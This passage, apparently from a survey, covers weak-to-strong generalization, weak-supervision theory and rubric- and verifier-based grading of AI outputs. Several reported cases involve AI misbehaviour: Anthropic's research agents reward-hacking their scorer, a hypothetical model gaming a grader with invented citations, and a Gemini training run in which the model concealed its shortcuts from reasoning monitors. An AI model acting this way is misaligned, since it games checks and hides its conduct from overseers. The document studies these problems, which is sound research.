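That assumption fails if a model's work is too complex for people to judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study first released in late 2023, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably label the code as safe or dangerous. The researchers studied this problem by analogy, with a small model in the place of the human supervisor:

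1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained the same large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling that the student could hope to reach.

Their measure, *performance gap recovered*, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

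```
performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)
```

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points, or 50%. The measure does not depend on the size of the gap, so scores of 60, 61 and 62 would also give 50%.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to pretrain them differed by a factor of up to ten million. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts:

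- *Language tasks.* On 22 standard classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half.
- *Chess puzzles.* Students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but more than 40% when the two models were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share.
- *Reward modeling.* A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, and developers use it to train the chatbot. Students recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

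The poor result on reward modeling matters most for oversight, because human judgments shape a model's behavior through this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models unless the methods improve.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023) tested several ways to help a strong student model learn from a weaker supervisor's labels, none of which helped in every setting. It measured recovery, the share of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels that the weakly supervised student closed. One method added a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training a series of increasingly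 large models, each on labels from the one before, helped on chess but not on reward modeling. Further pretraining on chat conversations, without their ratings, raised recovery on reward modeling by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Burns and colleagues describe their setting as "a special type of weakly supervised learning" and cite the Snorkel paper. They add that a weak model's errors depend on the example, which makes them harder to handle than random noise. They suggest that a strong pretrained model already represents the task internally and that the labels only need to draw this knowledge out, which gives the supervisor a smaller role than Ratner's experts have. The pretraining experiments of Zhu and colleagues fit that account.

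Two differences from the real problem could make the results too optimistic. Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, so a student might learn to imitate its human supervisor, mistakes included. The models in the study had not been pretrained to imitate small models, and larger students agreed less with their supervisors. The pretraining text also probably included questions much like the test tasks, whereas superhuman abilities might not appear in any text. An experiment with images partly addresses this second worry, because the student had learned from images without labels and still recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap.

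### What the data must look like

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses one theory for both rules and weak language models, treating each as a teacher that labels some inputs, sometimes wrongly, and abstains on the rest. In *pseudolabel correction*, the student makes fewer mistakes than the teacher on the inputs the teacher labeled. In *coverage expansion*, the student does well on the inputs where the teacher abstained.

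Earlier theory of weak supervision explained neither effect. The 2016 theorem rules them out by assuming that the votes are sufficient. A later bound by Fu and colleagues, applied to a simple two-class case, caps the student's error on labeled inputs at 4α(1 − α), where α is the teacher's error. If the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, the cap is 36%. The bound also counts every unlabeled input as an error.

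Lang and colleagues replace these assumptions with two conditions on neighboring inputs, such as a review and its paraphrases. *Robustness* requires the student to give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbors. *Expansion* requires the inputs that the teacher labeled wrongly or not at all to have enough neighbors that it labeled correctly. If both conditions hold, a student that copies the teacher's mistakes must also get many correctly labeled neighbors wrong, which raises its training loss.

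Suppose a teacher mislabels 20% of positive reviews. Suppose also that the neighbors of any large share of the correctly labeled reviews include at least 0.8 times that share of the mislabeled ones. If a student is right on 90% of the correctly labeled reviews and always gives neighboring reviews the same label, it must be right on at least 0.8 × 90% = 72% of the mislabeled ones. Its error on positive reviews is then at most 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 28% = 13.6%, compared with the teacher's 20%.

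If the teacher mislabels every input of some kind, those inputs may have no correctly labeled neighbors, and the argument gives no reason to expect a correction. The choice of student matters as well. The researchers used a teacher that calls a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative in the opposite case, and otherwise abstains. A student that only counts words could learn these two words and nothing else. They instead trained a simple classifier on text representations from a pretrained model, and reported the worst of five runs:

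| True label of the review | Teacher's error | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error where the teacher abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student did much better than guessing on reviews with neither word, but it corrected the teacher only on negative reviews. The measured expansion was also weaker for positive reviews, as the theory predicts. Measuring expansion required correctly labeled data and an approximate search, so a supervisor without ground truth could not easily check the condition in advance.

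Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, describe the requirement in simpler terms. Some examples contain an easy pattern that both models can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the strong model can use, and some contain both. The weak model uses the easy pattern to label the mixed examples correctly. The strong model learns the hard pattern from these examples and can then classify examples that contain only the hard pattern. Shin illustrates this in a Snorkel AI post, *Weak supervision for non-categorical applications + superalignment* (2024). A child recognizes a car by its wheels, while an adult also knows the body shape and the windshield, and so can recognize a car without wheels. The post connects weak supervision to superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems far more capable than people.

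Shin and colleagues tested the idea in both settings. In one, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion on 19 datasets. In the other, Snorkel's label model supervised a small neural network on nine WRENCH datasets. They estimated which examples contained both patterns and varied the share of these mixed examples in the training data. Students generally improved as the share rose. A student could do worse than its supervisor with too few mixed examples and approach the ceiling with many. The results support the mechanism but don't isolate it completely, because the method for finding mixed examples is noisy and, when a dataset has few of them, raising their share also shrinks the training set.

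### Automated research on the problem

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong training methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of its researchers first spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work. They used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion, and recovered 23% of the performance gap on a chat dataset. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

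This is far above the roughly 10% that OpenAI's students recovered on reward modeling, though the models and data differ. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports in its headline that the results then vanished in production. In the technical report, Anthropic describes agents that "reward-hacked", raising their score in ways the researchers had not anticipated. Anthropic now thinks the bottleneck is designing evaluations more than coming up with ideas.

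The agents also had access to a server that scored their attempts, so they could try one method after another and see which worked. The score was the performance gap recovered, and calculating it requires correct labels. People supervising a model on work they cannot check would have no such score.

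## Verifiers, rubrics and expert review, 2024 to 2026

When a task has no answer key, many developers now grade a model's work with a verifier or a rubric. A *verifier* is a program or model that scores an output's correctness or quality. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that a person or model uses to grade the output.

Both produce noisy signals, as labeling functions do. But a labeling function attached one of a few labels to a sentence or an X-ray report, while a verifier may have to grade dozens of pages. The verifier's score is often used as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

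### Grading a 30-page report

Bronsdon (2026) interviewed Ratner about this problem in *Every AI Agent Has an Evaluation Gap*, for the podcast Chain of Thought. Ratner contrasted a hard math question, which anyone can grade by comparing a number with the answer key, with a 30-page legal research report with 50 citations. Even people find it hard to tell whether such a report is good. Snorkel AI worked with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, on a benchmark of similar tasks, which Ratner said might take a person 5 to 15 hours each.

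A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller ones. For the legal report, the criteria might be whether it names the governing statute and whether each cited case supports the sentence that cites it. A short program can check that the 50 cases exist, but a lawyer, or a language model acting as a judge, has to decide whether they support the argument. Snorkel AI's *The right tool for the job* distinguishes rubrics that cover a whole dataset from those that experts write for a single prompt. Some rubrics apply only to the finished output, while others also apply to the steps that led to it.

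In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores as training rewards for tasks without a single correct answer. Scale AI reports on its page for the paper that the trained model scored 0.32 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, compared with 0.25 when the judge gave one overall rating instead. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so the test resembles the training.

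### Combining weak verifiers

If a model answers the same question 100 times, at least one answer may be correct, but someone still has to pick it out. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, including Ré, measure how often this selection fails. Their *generation-verification gap* is the share of questions for which the model gives at least one correct answer, minus the share for which a selection method picks a correct one. Their system, Weaver, applies the label model to verifiers.

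Weaver combines 33 openly available models. Some are reward models, which give a continuous score, and others are language models that judge an answer correct or incorrect. Individual verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. The author of a poor labeling function can rewrite it, but Weaver's users have to take the verifiers as they are, so the system first prepares their scores:

1. It rescales the scores and turns each into a yes or no vote, using a threshold.
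2. It drops verifiers whose votes are too lopsided to be informative, such as those that accept nearly everything when only half the answers are correct.
3. It estimates the remaining verifiers' accuracies from their agreements.
4. It calculates the probability that each answer is correct and picks the highest.

For the third step, let π be the share of answers that are correct, aᵢ the probability that verifier *i* accepts a correct answer, and bᵢ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the verifiers err independently, then for any two of them

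```
P(i and j both accept) = π·a_i·a_j + (1 − π)·b_i·b_j
P(i accepts)           = π·a_i + (1 − π)·b_i
```

The votes give the left-hand sides, and Weaver finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit all these equations. It still needs some graded answers to estimate π and set the thresholds. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used about 1% of the test questions, which was 5 to 10 questions with 100 answers each, or 500 to 1,000 graded answers. They also used the benchmarks' training questions to exclude reward models that ranked answers no better than chance. In one test, estimating π from 1% of the questions gave an average score of 84.5%, and using 5% gave 87.5%. Using more than 5% did not raise the score further.

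The main experiment used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, to write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of math, science and other academic subjects. GPQA Diamond, the hardest of them, has graduate-level science questions.

| Method of choosing an answer | Average of four benchmarks | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common of the 100 answers | 72.2% | 47.4% |
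| One top-ranked reward model | 72.7% | 49.7% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% | 81.0% |

Weaver reduced the gap from 19.7 points under a majority vote to 4.2. Weighting explains only part of the improvement. With the same verifiers, Weaver beat a plain average by 2.4 to 10.1 points. Removing the uninformative verifiers also raised Weaver's average score from 79.4% to 85.2% in a separate test.

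The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it was much larger with smaller models. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers and the verifiers were no larger, the pool contained a correct answer for 97.4% of questions. A majority vote selected a correct answer for 57.2% of questions and Weaver for 70.0%, so Weaver failed on more than a quarter of the questions that the model had answered correctly at least once.

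The researchers also trained a small model on Weaver's probabilistic labels, much as Snorkel trains an end model. The small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, so it did not outperform its labels, but it cut the compute needed for verification by 99.97%.

The researchers could measure success because all four benchmarks have answer keys. Legal reports can be partly right, and many different versions of a report can be acceptable, so these results are only indirect evidence about grading them.

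### Judges that make the same mistakes

The equations above hold only if the verifiers' errors are independent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between pairs of verifiers' scores. But an average over hundreds of pairs can hide a few pairs that score almost identically, and the equations require independence among correct answers and among wrong answers separately. The researchers attribute the shrinking benefit of extra verifiers to correlated biases on hard examples.

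Verifiers' errors can be correlated just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two verifiers are each right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each is right 80% of the time overall, so if their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 4% of them. If their errors are independent only within each difficulty level, both are wrong on 6.25%. Fitting separate label models for easier and harder questions, with adjusted thresholds, raised the smaller system's score from 70.0% to 74.8%. However, the researchers used the correct answers to sort the questions by difficulty.

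In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe lists several biases of AI judges, including a tendency to favor their own outputs and trouble grading answers to problems they cannot solve. Because of this trouble with grading, judges of similar ability could fail together on the hardest tasks, where people most need help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues more generally that similarity between capable models weakens their oversight of each other.

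A Meta study from September 2026 found that AI judges from two companies both preferred AI-written sections of computer science papers to the published originals. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from each paper and had a model write a replacement of roughly the same length. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. The judges compared the two versions in both orders and chose the AI-written one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Judges that share a preference could mislead a label model that assumes they are independent, as the five copies of a coin toss did.

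Meta assumed that the experts' sections were better. It collected 38 human judgments comparing a writing model before and after training, but none comparing AI-written sections with the originals. Some readers might have agreed with the judges.

### Faults in the rubric

A detailed rubric made the result more lopsided. When GPT-5.6 wrote grading criteria for each task and a judge applied them, the AI-written section scored higher every time. Meta found that these rubrics rewarded breadth and fluency and penalized authors for leaving things out on purpose. A judge can apply such a rubric perfectly and still give the wrong grade, and adding more judges who use the same rubric won't correct the error.

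To fix this, Meta revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert passages scored higher. In a preliminary test with five held-out papers, the average gap went from 4.2 points in the AI's favor to 2.76 in the experts' favor over seven rounds. The revision treated the expert passages as ground truth, so it depended on the same assumption about quality.

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) propose a taxonomy of the ways rubrics fail, along with automated checks. Most of them work at Snorkel AI, and one, Varma, coauthored the 2019 essay. They argue that developers cannot diagnose a rubric's faults just from how well a model performs after training on it.

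Snorkel AI also uses disagreements between reviewers to find faults in its scoring criteria. Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, reports that when two reviewers score the same response differently, the cause is usually an inconsistency in the criteria, which the company can then correct. A label model would instead use the disagreement to estimate how reliable each reviewer is. Neither approach detects a fault that produces no disagreement, such as a rubric that leads every reviewer to reward padding.

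AI judges can also apply a rule differently when it is part of a long rubric. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked judges whether a response broke a rule, first with the rule alone and then as part of a larger set. In one example, a chatbot encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged the response for breaking a rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the full set.

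The judges were almost always more lenient with the larger set, and every model tested became less consistent as the number of rules grew. Further training and clearer rules helped, but prompting the judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. Developers could also check each criterion separately, at a higher cost, but consistent verdicts could still be wrong.

### Training against a grader

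In data programming, writing a labeling function does not change the data it labels. A rule for labeling X-ray reports, for example, has a fixed accuracy on those reports, which a label model can try to estimate. In reinforcement learning, training against a grader changes the model's outputs, and the model can learn to reward-hack, scoring well with the grader without doing the task well.

A made-up example shows how this affects accuracy. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the grader correctly judges 95% of the correct answers and 95% of the wrong ones. The wrong answers it accepts contain invented citations in the proper format. The model learns to produce such answers half the time and otherwise behaves as before. The grader now accepts 75% of answers instead of 50%, while the share that are correct has fallen from 50% to 25%. The same grader's accuracy has dropped from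 95% to 47.5%.

Weaver largely avoids this problem in its main experiments because the model that writes the answers does not train on the scores. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 answers favors those the verifiers overrate, but it cannot create new kinds of mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest using Weaver's labels to train models next. Weaver's estimates of the verifiers' accuracy might then become invalid as the model changed.

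Training against a grader can also hide the problem. Google found this in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

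Someone who monitored only the wording would have seen a large improvement. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

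Another response is to keep revising the grader as the model changes. Meta trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model against its revised rubrics, looked for weaknesses in the new writing, and repeated this. After two rounds, the best version scored 9.6 on paper sections, on a scale where human writing scores 10. Researchers who compared sections for their own papers preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's 16 times out of 18. On Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0.

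The scores came from Meta's own rubrics, which the researchers acknowledge may still favor their model. The method also needs expert writing for comparison, so developers would have to find some other reference for work that no expert can do.

### Ratner's position in 2026

In the April interview, Ratner said that people's ability to build things with AI had outpaced their ability to measure what it can do. Tasks now involve more context, more steps and more complicated outputs, and he thinks evaluation has fallen behind on all of these. He argued that a team that cannot measure a model can neither improve it nor deploy it safely. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and Chen (2026) also say that evaluation methods lag behind capabilities. They work at Surge AI, another company that sells expert data.

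Ratner estimated that 40 to 50% of the time spent on a data point or environment at Snorkel AI goes into review and quality control, which he called "basically labeling". An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a developer's computer, where an AI agent carries out a task. The estimate applies to Snorkel's quality standard, and he did not explain how the company measured it.

Ratner doubts that models can do this work alone. He compared a model that generates its own training data to a student who has to write a curriculum for a subject he knows nothing about, and said that such data won't fill the model's blind spots. He makes an exception for distillation, in which a larger model trains a smaller one.

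The results on weak-to-strong generalization don't settle whether Ratner is right, because the student models probably drew on knowledge from pretraining, while he is talking about knowledge that a model lacks.

Ratner also doesn't think hiring more people is enough, since even experts can misjudge where a model will fail. He proposes keeping experts at the center and using AI to speed up every part of their work.

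Ratner still thinks, as in the 2019 essay, that developers control a model mainly through its data. But the approach in that essay was meant to spare experts from labeling case by case, and in his 2026 account they spend much of their time reviewing individual cases. Rubrics preserve part of the original idea, because an expert writes down the reasons for a grade and others can reuse them, but they save less labor when each prompt needs its own rubric.

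Snorkel AI's business changed in the same direction. According to Deutscher, the company's first product, Snorkel Flow, was software that helped customers label their own data. In 2025 the company switched to selling finished datasets, and it now relies on tens of thousands of human experts. In September 2026 it raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, and Ratner put its annualized revenue at $375 million. Snorkel AI said the investment would help it build "the frontier lab for AI data".

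Ratner's position suits that business. Customers would have less reason to buy data from Snorkel AI if models could supply their own training data or if cheap crowd labor were good enough. He also said that most of the company's data is valuable only if it exposes a model's failures, so the company has both direct experience of where models fall short and a financial reason to emphasize it. Snorkel AI does fund public benchmarks that others can use to check claims about model failures. It started with $3 million in grants and had raised the commitment to $30 million by November 2026, when *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) compared two Claude models on the company's blog.

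In the interview, Ratner did not discuss alignment or the problem of overseeing models more capable than their supervisors. When he spoke of deploying AI safely and responsibly, he meant avoiding costly errors in business use. His company, however, published Shin's 2024 post on weak supervision and superalignment, and Deutscher reports that the company plans to invest in AI safety initiatives.
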